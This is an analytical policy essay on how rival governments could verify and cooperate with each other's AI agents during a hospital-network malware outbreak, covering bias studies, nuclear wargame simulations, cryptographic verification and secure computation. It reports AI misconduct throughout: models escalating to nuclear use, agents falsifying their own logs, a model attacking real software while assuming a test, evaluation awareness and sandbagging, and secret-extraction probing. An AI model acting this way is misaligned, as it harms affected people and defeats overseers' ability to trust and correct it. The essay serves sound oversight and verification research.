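In the basic version, the partner never learned what the model had chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own if the prompt described the partner as its continuation, a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals, and valued other partners' credits less. It became more generous when told that future partners would see a record of its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, and gave more credits and more of its preferred tasks to distant partners when its actions were public. But publicity did not make Sol more willing to accept its own shutdown for a partner's benefit, or less willing to let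 a partner shut down.

Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every partner, whether or not its actions were public. It gave their credits the same weight as its own and let itself be shut down to keep a partner running. In the earlier calculations of relative gains, that corresponds to a *k* of −1, which few governments would want in an agent dealing with a rival.

Fable was less protective of a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. It also began to favour its own copies when the prompt described a repeated evaluation that scored each model by its average credits. The same prompt made Sol and GLM less cooperative in general.

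Perrault and Wilder never described a partner as foreign, so applying their results to rival states is a guess. If the results carry over, a public record of each agent's work during the outbreak would get more help from agents like Sol and GLM but make little difference to one like Fable.

### Does the developer's country matter?

Evidence conflicts on whether American models always favour the United States and Chinese models always favour China. If they did, governments could plan around the bias more easily.

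*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. It asked each model to help shift power from one party to another, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the party that would lose out. The models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. The odds of refusal were 16% lower for requests against the United States when the user would gain the power, and 21% lower when the other party would simply lose it. American and Chinese models both leaned this way, but the bias was small. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

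Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training tilted most of the models they tested towards the developer's side. Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared seven small open models before and after this stage. Each model read about clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

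Six out of seven is weak evidence, since seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support (*p* = 0.032). But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The other three Chinese models finished near neutral or somewhat against it.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different behaviour. Bladon and Bent asked models which country was in the right, while Martorell and colleagues measured whom a model would help. A model could take China's side over a border clash yet be equally willing to help Chinese and American users. Bladon and Bent also used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, whereas PowerBench included commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. With only 12 models from each country, PowerBench could also have missed a modest difference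 between the two groups.

Two other papers offer evidence against the idea that models simply favour their home country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on contradictory sources in different languages. It found some evidence that models favour the main language of their home country, but models from both East and West also tended to favour text in Chinese and discount text in Russian. Messages with fixed fields instead of sentences would avoid much of this language bias.

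None of these studies measured how an agent treats another country's agent. PowerBench comes closest. It found that when a user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power and rose by about 40% for requests that would not. If one of B's agents asked for control of a shared scanner, A's agent might refuse because the request came from a machine, regardless of its nationality.

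The two governments should therefore measure each model's bias instead of guessing it from the developer's country. Instructions can reduce a bias without removing it. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its odds in favour of China fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1.

Removing country names may not be enough either. In a test with invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. The safest option might be to number all six agents in a single series. The messaging software could confirm who sent each message and pass only the sender's number to the receiving agent. The drawback is that if B's agents started sending false reports, the software would have to track which senders had been wrong.

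### Agents in national roles

In crisis simulations, researchers tell a model to act for a state and observe how far it escalates. Fujimoto and Benz describe an early example by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 later models and found that better reasoning did not prevent this behavior, but the models in both studies are now old.

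*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead used single multiple-choice questions that asked eight models to advise a real state in a crisis. It repeated each question five times with the options in random order.

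*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés from NATO countries in a dispute over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters.

| Simulation | Models | Runs | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, threats of strategic strikes in 76% |
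| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of crisis answers, use in under 2% |
| Wolfe | 1 | One game, five turns | No nuclear threat and no open conflict |

The gap between 95% and under 2% arises partly because the first figure counts games and the second counts individual choices. Each of Payne's games contained about 31 choices, and if every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating and every game ended with a winner.

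The state a model was told to play also strongly affected its choices. Jensen and colleagues had models play different states in the same scenarios, and the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time as North Korea but 10% of the time as the United States. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and possible nuclear strikes changed any model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the differences between states may reflect real policy, since models playing China sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If A tells its agent only that it represents A, the agent may copy what it has read about A's past conduct, including habits that A wants to avoid in a joint operation.

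The developer's country again explained little of the difference between models. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often, though all three are Chinese. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, so an agent that answers B's warning correctly once may not do so the next time.

In Payne's games, the models had eight ways to make a concession and never used any of them, even when they were losing. In an outbreak response, an agent that behaved this way would be a poor partner when it needed to admit that a network it had marked as clean was infected.

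Deadlines mattered too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effects. A ten-hour operation also has a deadline, though both sides would lose if they missed it.

The simulation also sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player. In several cases, the player considered how to exploit the other side's uncertainty instead of clearing it up. If A mistook a crash for a betrayal, B's agents could likewise consider how to exploit the mistake instead of correcting it.

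### Does role-play predict real behaviour?

A model's record in a nuclear game is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner in a hospital network. A model playing a Cold War leader may simply be reproducing what it has read about such leaders, and Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. The prompt in the George Mason game penalised escalation, which Wolfe gives as a likely reason for the model's restraint. Experts who reviewed that game thought the model was more measured than the real Russian leadership. Perrault and Wilder write that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models cooperate, and that results from a simple simulation may not predict what the same models do elsewhere.

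Role-play is still relevant despite this objection. An instruction to act for state A also gives an agent a role, from which it will infer how its government wants it to behave. Perrault and Wilder argue that once models can affect the real world, their behaviour matters even if it comes from guesses about what people expect.

The best answer would come from a study of whether models' behavior in the games predicts their behavior in a more realistic setting. Researchers could rank about 20 models by how they treat a rival in a game, then give the same models working tools on a realistic copy of a hospital network, with as few signs as possible that it is a test, and rank them again. If the two rankings were similar, governments could use the cheap games to screen agents. If they were unrelated, the rates of escalation in the games would be weak evidence of how agents would behave in joint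 operations.

Testers could run a smaller experiment to find out which kind of partiality affects a particular agent. They would send it the same warnings about infected networks, mixed with some false ones, and change only the label, the model or the role each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 13.3% and 7.6%, they would need about 450 warnings for each label, or roughly four passes through the list of 120 networks. They would need more if the agent's decisions within one pass tended to resemble each other. They should score what the agent does, because the summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often left out motives that its choices revealed.

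## Checking what the other side's agent is and does

A government can run that experiment on its own agent as often as it likes, but it needs its rival's consent to test the rival's agent. It also has to know that the agent it tested is the one the rival uses in the operation.

Suppose A's agents receive this message in the fourth hour of the outbreak: "Agent 5: network 88 clean, last scan 14:10." Network 88 and agent 5 are both in B. Before relying on the message, A would want to know who sent it, whether the agreed model wrote it, whether agent 5 has kept to its permissions, and whether the agent will behave well in a case nobody has tested. With existing methods, A can answer the first question almost completely but can hardly answer the last.

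### Who sent the message

Digital signatures identify the sender of a message. Each agent's messaging software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and both governments hold the matching public key. The software signs each message with the private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message. The governments should exchange public keys in person before any emergency, since an attacker who swapped the keys could sign messages as anyone. Each message also needs a serial number and a time. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine report that a network is clean and resend it after the network has been reinfected.

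A valid signature proves only that someone with agent 5's key sent exactly this message. An officer in B's ministry could use the same key, so the signature does not prove that an AI wrote the message, nor does it prove that network 88 is clean. Malware could also steal the key, so the named officials need a way to cancel keys by telephone.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and found that Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' intermediate output. These signatures let each company's own systems detect tampering, but an outsider cannot use them to confirm where a message came from. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion.

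### Whether the agreed model is running

Engineers can identify a model by its hash, a short string computed from its weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and finding different weights with the same hash is infeasible. But B could send A the right hash while running another model, so A needs evidence other than B's word that the running agent's weights match the hash.

One candidate is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Vendors sell this as confidential computing. The check would go like this:

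1. After the joint tests, both governments record the hash of agent 5's weights and of its instructions.
2. When agent 5 starts up, the sealed part of the processor loads the weights and computes their hash.
3. A sends a fresh random number, so that B cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the hashes, the random number and agent 5's message with a key that the manufacturer built in.
5. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with its records.

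*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system of this kind, whose signature ties an output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. The system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result, which saves a good deal of time. Covering the instructions matters as much as covering the weights, because deleting two phrases from the prompt in the collective-risk game nearly doubled Qwen's contributions.

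If the check succeeds, A knows that the model it tested wrote the message, provided that A trusts the chip. Song notes that this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and its defences against eavesdropping on the hardware. A bank may accept that, but a rival state has to consider whether the other government could have compromised the manufacturer. The products also aren't quite ready. Ansari found that chip makers and cloud companies sell the technology, but none of the four large providers he examined offered it through its main model service. B could also run a second, unattested agent on another machine.

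### Proof without a trusted chip

With a cryptographic proof of inference, A would not have to trust the chip maker. B publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash does. B then turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and computes a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt, produced this message. A can check the proof without repeating the calculation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, A learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

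Until recently this was far too slow for large models. The table combines figures from Xia, Xu and Wang (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), Song, and Solberg (*Sable*, 2026). The hardware and set-ups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Size of model proved | Reported cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | Yes |
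| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | 400 billion, with 16 billion in use for each token | 71 to 93 times as long as a server takes to read the text | Yes |

These costs seem acceptable in an emergency. If the agents made 20 model calls for each network, at 4,096 tokens a call, the 120 networks would need 2,400 proofs. At Sable's rates, the proofs would cost about $154 and take 62 hours on one graphics processor, so seven processors could keep up with a ten-hour operation. A state's best agent would probably have far more than 32 billion parameters, which would make the proofs more expensive, but even a hundredfold increase would be small compared with the damage from disabling 120 hospital networks.

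The remaining problems concern more what the proofs cover. Both newer systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary servers round their results slightly differently. In Sable, this version's preferred next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, so the governments would have to test and deploy the whole-number version, not the original. Sable would also reveal a closed model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for open-weight models. FlashProve does not detect when someone cuts a reply short. If agent 5 wrote "network 88 clean except for two machines", B could remove everything after "clean" and the proof would still hold.

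Methods that need less computation check only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, where zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its full proof, but the lightweight proof covers only a path through the network and reveals the weights along it. Song's system works with a model's ordinary arithmetic and checks random samples, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. That gap is tolerable when the aim is to catch a company secretly serving a cheaper model, but less so when a rival might want to alter one word.

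Even a complete proof would show only that the agreed model produced the message from the data it received. If B's scanner missed dormant malware, or someone fed the agent a false scan, the proof would be valid and network 88 would still be infected.

### Whether the agent kept to its permissions

To check that agent 5 did only what the draft mandate permits, both sides need a record of its actions that neither the agent nor its government can alter.

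The log has to come from a gateway, a program that every command from the agent to the hospital network must pass through. An agent that writes its own log can falsify it, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. Every 15 minutes, each side sends the other its latest hash. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but once B has sent it, B can't alter earlier entries without A finding out when it inspects them. Auditors can then ask to see randomly chosen entries and compare them with the permitted list, although this does reveal those entries to the other side.

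The same method helps to test whether reports are true. Suppose B reports that all 60 of its networks are clean, but six are still infected. A picks networks at random for a technician from a neutral country to scan again. A must pick them after B has committed to its list, or B could clean those networks first. Ten scans have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six, and 20 scans have a 92% chance.

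An audit can miss an agent that reaches a machine by a route that avoids the gateway, or one that uses a permitted action for a bad purpose, such as isolating a healthy machine to slow a hospital down. Catching the second kind requires judging why the agent acted, and developers often give this job to another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

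### The case nobody tested

During the operation, agent 5 might find a hospital whose backups also carry the malware, or whose ventilators depend on an infected server. If no test included such a case, the governments can only estimate how the agent will act from the cases they did test.

In the joint test plan, the testers reserve about 300 runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If an agent fails with probability *f* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes them all is

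(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰

An agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every test, so a clean record gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% but does not show that it is zero. If each test covers one network, a 1% failure rate would still mean a 70% chance of at least one failure among 120 networks. To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the governments would need about 7,000 tests without a failure.

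The bound requires the tests to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Three hundred runs that differ only in the name of the hospital are closer to one test than to 300. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones tested.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the UK institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the worst case, an agent always behaves well when it has that thought. Then 288 of the 300 tests would reveal nothing about its conduct in use, and the other 12 would show only that the failure rate is below about 22%.

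The real figure is probably much better, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a closer measure from Anthropic's own audit. In 43% of the transcripts, readings from inside Mythos 5.2 linked its sense of being in a test to an actual choice. If those tests were worthless and the rest were sound, 300 clean runs would leave 171 useful ones and a bound of 1.7%. But as cheema complains, Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

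An agent's suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if it were equally suspicious in real operations, since it would then behave the same way in both. But mistaking a real operation for a test is also dangerous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a cyber evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An agent that took the hospital outbreak for a drill might likewise switch off machines that patients depend on.

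A government could also tell its agent to hide what it can do. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models could deliberately underperform in an evaluation, on instruction or by their own choice. B might want its agents to do this so that A underrates them.

More realistic tests would help somewhat. The governments could also hide a few decoy networks among the 120, known only to the named officials, and watch how the agents treat them during the operation. An agent that cannot tell decoys from hospitals has to treat them alike, so how it treats the decoys is evidence of how it treats the hospitals. But this evidence would come from only a small number of decoys, and only after the agents had started work.

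### What weapons inspectors could measure

Arms control let rivals check each other's weapons without much trust. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed. The inspectors did not have to open a missile or learn how the warheads worked.

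The United States and the Soviet Union also tested their verification methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. They wanted to find out whether each side could confirm that the other's tests stayed under 150 kilotons, the limit in a treaty the two countries had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. In one method, they calculated the size of the explosion from how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable buried near the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for verification. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment as a precedent in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and judge verification research particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals.

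A neutron count is easier to agree on than a model's disposition (its tendency to act in certain ways). Both sides accept the physics, which neither can change, and each can take the detector apart. The count also bears directly on whether the treaty bans a missile, because that depends on how many warheads the missile carries. That number stays the same from one day to the next unless someone does a lot of visible work to change it.

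A disposition is what an agent would do in situations that mostly haven't happened. Changing one sentence in the agent's instructions can change it, and B can do that in a minute. Researchers are trying to read dispositions from a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The closest equivalent to a neutron count for an AI agent is the hash of its weights, which either side can recompute to settle any dispute. The hash identifies the model exactly but doesn't show how it will behave.

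### Can anyone verify restraint?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between states that used advanced models in military roles. They reason that arms control depends on each side being able to verify that the other is reducing risk, and that no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Models in simulations have escalated and deceived, sometimes against a supervisor's orders, and they argue that nobody could detect a state's agent doing the same outside a simulation.

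The crisis simulations are weak evidence of how often a model would escalate in practice, but even a small chance of nuclear use would make verification necessary.

Investigators learned of the Hugging Face intrusion, though only afterwards, so the claim that nobody could detect a disobedient agent goes too far. Detection that late would be useless after a missile launch but quite useful after a hospital intrusion.

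Verification can make an arms control agreement more valuable, but an agreement can exist without it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and decades of negotiation have failed to give it a formal verification regime. Fujimoto and Benz themselves discuss the convention as a warning that agreements without verification may provide little security. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that an agreement requires verification.

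Their best-supported premise is that no method can verify that an agent will show restraint. Signatures, attestation and proofs of inference establish who sent a message and which model wrote it. Behavioural tests put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under assumptions that may not hold if the model can tell it is being tested. None of these methods can guarantee what a model will decide in a new crisis.

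But nuclear inspectors never met that standard either. They counted missiles and could not verify what the Soviet leadership would decide in a crisis. The INF Treaty worked by limiting what each side was able to do. Fujimoto and Benz's argument is therefore a serious objection to any agreement that relies on a model's good judgement, but a much weaker objection to one that restricts what the model can access. Both governments can inspect a list of agent 5's log-ins. If those log-ins open only 60 hospital networks, the damage the agent can do is limited whatever its disposition, as long as the restrictions hold.

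### Verifying agreements between states

Most research on verification between states concerns limits on building AI, not joint operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside, to intercept data passing between chips or to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical layers until substantial further research is done. The human layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

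Their scheme covers thousands of chips running for months. Six agents clearing hospital networks might need only a few dozen chips for a day, which a data centre's power meter would hardly register. The human layers suit this case better, since an engineer who knows that B has swapped its model can report it however few chips are involved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also includes whistleblowers among its 28 possible mechanisms, along with automated code reviews and sting operations.

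Fifteen of Ansari's 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but he rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state owns the servers, employs the staff and can pressure the suppliers, so checks designed to catch a dishonest company would have to be much stronger to work against a government.

The checks also have to be worth the time and resources they take. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled an agreement to pause the development of frontier AI and found that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Growing computing power shortens the time in which the other side can respond to a secret advance, and in one example cooperation holds only through month 18.9. In an outbreak, the same problem arises within hours. If checking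 every message delayed each agent by 15 minutes per network, its pace would fall from two networks an hour to one and a third, and six agents would clear 80 networks in ten hours instead of 120. Signatures take a fraction of a second to check, so the agents can check them on every message. Proofs and log audits should run in the background, on a sample.

### Measures that need no access to the model

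Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and contact, without agreed limits on what either side may have. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and point to these measures as another tool from the Cold War. Several would suit two governments that will not let each other near their models:

- They exchange public keys and telephone numbers, and send a signed test message once a month.
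- Each gives the other the hash of its agent's weights and instructions, and announces when either changes. A hash does not reveal what it was computed from.
- Each declares the internet addresses from which its agents will work, so that the other can distinguish a clean-up from an intrusion.
- During an operation, each posts an officer in the other's control room, as Russia did in Colorado.
- After any serious failure, each sends the other a written account of what its agent did and what has changed since.

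None of these measures would stop a government that had decided to cheat. B could send the hash of one model and run another, or describe a deliberate act as a fault. The measures are more useful against misunderstanding, which may be the more likely danger in an outbreak. They also create a record before a crisis. If B has missed three monthly test messages, or has changed its agent twice without announcing it, A can find out before it sends anyone a list of 120 infected networks.

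## Sharing information and capabilities with a rival

A list of 120 infected hospital networks would help both states' agents clear the infections. Anyone planning an attack on those hospitals could also use it to decide where to begin, and a rival that receives the list keeps it after the operation ends.

### What a rival could keep

Two states might send each other seven kinds of item, which the table puts in rough order from least to most sensitive.

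| Item | Example in the outbreak | What the rival could do with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Malware is spreading through hospital scanners | Estimate how quickly the sender notices an attack |
| Status report | Network 88 clean, last scan 14:10 | Work out which hospitals recover slowly |
| Data | Scan records and network plans | Plan an attack on the same networks |
| Test methods | The simulated outbreak and its scoring | Train an agent to pass the tests, or to attack better |
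| Tools | The program that finds and removes the malware | Take it apart and write malware that it misses |
| Model access | Permission to send questions to A's model | Train its own model on the answers, or look for prompts that make A's model misbehave |
| Weights | A copy of A's model | Run, retrain and study it indefinitely |

The order of sensitivity can change from case to case. For example, an open model's weights are already public, so they are less sensitive than the plan of a real hospital's network.

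The items also lose their value at different speeds. A status report from 14:10 is nearly useless the next morning. A hospital can change its passwords in a day, but it may need years to replace the old machines that let the malware in, and a plan showing those machines stays useful to an attacker until then. If A lets B use its model, A can cut off that access in a second, but B keeps the answers it has collected. A cannot take back the model's weights once it has shared them.

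A can often send only part of the item. For example, B's agents don't need a full plan of A's networks if A tells them which ones connect to B's, because only those can carry the malware across the border.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed framework for such decisions, although they designed it for joint research on AI safety. They consider four risks:

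- **Advancing the global frontier.** Joint work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- **Advancing the rival in particular.** The rival may gain more than its partner, from the results or from the people and resources it gets access to.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** The work may reveal secrets about something other than AI. Two states that study how AI could attack digital infrastructure, for example, may have to describe their own.
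- **Giving an opening for harm.** A partner may hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or misuse shared resources.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Global frontier | Rival in particular | Sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
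| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest risk ratings because they record common knowledge and can be written without access to an AI system. States do sometimes use standards to promote their own industries, but Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of the standards process as the exception.

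Verification research rarely makes an AI system better, and the partners can limit it to checking claims they all know about. They could follow the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But designing checks for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owner protects it. A partner could also build a backdoor into the verification software to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to find flaws.

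Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Sharing it is risky because it has many uses, and a partner could divert computing power meant for safety experiments to something harmful. But sharing also makes each partner more likely to notice what the other does with the equipment.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers draw out a model's best performance with techniques that a rival could use to improve its own models. Telling a model to think step by step began as one of these techniques, and some developers now build step-by-step reasoning into their products. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks or biological weapons also contain expert knowledge. A joint test may also give the rival access to the model itself.

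The ratings are judgements, and none in the table is above "moderate". All the institutions behind the paper are in North America or Europe, so Chinese officials might rate some of the risks differently. The framework covers only the risks of each area and leaves the benefits for later work.

### From research to a live operation

The framework fits the preparations well, since the mandate and the message format are protocols and the joint test plan is an evaluation. The framework's warning about sensitive information also applies to the simulated copy of the 120 networks. Each state could lower that risk by replacing its real hospitals in the simulation with invented ones that run the same kinds of software.

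This analysis of research cooperation applies less well to the ten-hour operation. Scan results reveal little about how to build AI, so the two risks about capabilities mostly disappear unless the states also share tools, model access or weights. The other two risks grow, because the operation involves real hospitals and an agent with a log-in can do damage immediately. An agent clearing two networks an hour also has only minutes to review what it sends, while researchers can take weeks.

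A deeper problem is that the framework doesn't account for the harm of withholding information. Protocols are safe to share because both sides already know what is in them, but in an outbreak the most useful message tells the other side something it doesn't know.

### How to share an answer without the data

Sometimes the states need an answer that depends on both sides' secrets, but don't need to see each other's secrets. Secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a result from their private numbers. Each party learns only the result and what it can infer from it.

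Before the operation starts, the two governments need to know whether they have enough capacity between them. Suppose the operation needs 120 units, and A has 70 free and B has 65. If a joint calculation returned the exact total of 135, A could subtract its own 70 and learn B's figure. With three states, A would learn only the combined figure for the other two. The two governments' calculation should therefore return only a yes or no to whether their combined capacity reaches 120.

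One way to calculate this is a garbled circuit:

1. The governments write the question as a circuit of simple logic gates. It takes in the binary digits of both numbers and ends in a yes or a no.
2. A's computer replaces the 0 and the 1 on each wire with two random codes. It encrypts each gate so that one code from each input wire unlocks exactly one output code.
3. A sends B the encrypted circuit and the codes for A's own number. The codes look random, so B can't tell which digits they stand for.
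4. B gets the codes for its own number by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives B one of two codes for each digit without showing A which one B took.
5. B works through the circuit to a single final code, which means either yes or no, and sends it back to A.

The basic version assumes that both sides follow the steps. A could cheat by building a circuit that tests whether B has at least 60 units, so rivals would need a stronger version in which A has to prove that it built the agreed circuit. This version takes more computation, but the circuit is so small that the delay would hardly matter.

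Even an honest yes to whether A and B together have at least 120 units reveals something about how many B has. If A has 70, it learns that B has at least 50. If A had none, it would learn that B has exactly 120, because three agents can hold no more than that.

A could learn more by asking repeatedly and entering false numbers. If it enters 60, it finds out whether B has at least 60, and each further question can halve the remaining range. Seven questions are enough to find B's exact number if it is a whole number from 0 to 120, because 2⁷ is 128. The governments should therefore allow the question only once per operation.

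Secure computation also doesn't check that the inputs are true. If B enters 100 units but has only 20, the computation returns yes and the operation starts 30 units short. To discourage this, each side could commit to its number beforehand by sending a hash of the number and a long random string, then let a neutral country inspect the number and the string after the crisis. Without the random string, the other side could hash all 121 possible numbers and see which one matched.

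### Satellites with secret orbits

Researchers have proposed the same approach for satellites, whose owners often keep exact orbits secret. Companies fear that exact positions would help competitors judge their satellites' abilities, and governments fear for national security. In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a Russian one, Cosmos 2251, destroying both. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, telescope data had suggested that the two would miss each other, but data from either satellite's instruments would have indicated otherwise.

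After the crash, the four largest satellite communications companies began sending their satellites' orbits to a private firm, Analytical Graphics, which warned them of close approaches. This works only if every satellite owner trusts the firm, which is unlikely if the owners are rival militaries.

In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked cryptographers for a method that needed no trusted firm. In 2014 *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, from the American research institute RAND, examined whether two satellite owners could compute the chance of a collision by secure multiparty computation. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) took up this proposal in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*. Hanke and Karl (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, instead proposed fully homomorphic encryption,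 which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Scientific American reported that a working prototype took 90 seconds to check one pair of satellites, while an ordinary calculation takes milliseconds. At that speed, one machine would need almost three years to check 1,000 satellites against another 1,000, so the satellites' owners would first have to rule out most pairs using public data. Computers have become faster since then. But nobody was using the method in practice at the time of the report, and Petersen and Butler still describe its suitability for satellites in space as largely unexplored.

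The satellite work is good evidence that rivals could calculate a shared risk without revealing their secrets, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to do so. The capacity question would at least be far easier to compute than a collision risk, and the governments would need to ask it only once.

### What an agent lets slip

Secure computation protects a number only while it stays inside the protocol. If A's agents know that A has 70 units, one of them might mention the figure when B's agent asks it to take on more networks.

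Even rare slips add up. Suppose each of A's agents gives away a secret in one message out of every 1,000. If the three agents clear 60 networks and send 20 messages about each, they send 1,200 messages, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

To bring that down to 5%, the agents would have to leak less than once in about 23,000 messages.

Each government could measure how often its own agent leaks secrets by planting made-up ones in the agent's instructions. Another of its models would play the rival's agent and try to extract them, sometimes by asking directly and sometimes by claiming that a hospital's safety depends on the answer. If the agent answered about 3,000 messages without a leak, the government could be 95% confident that the leak rate is below one in 1,000 for that kind of questioning, but a rival would probably think of other kinds.

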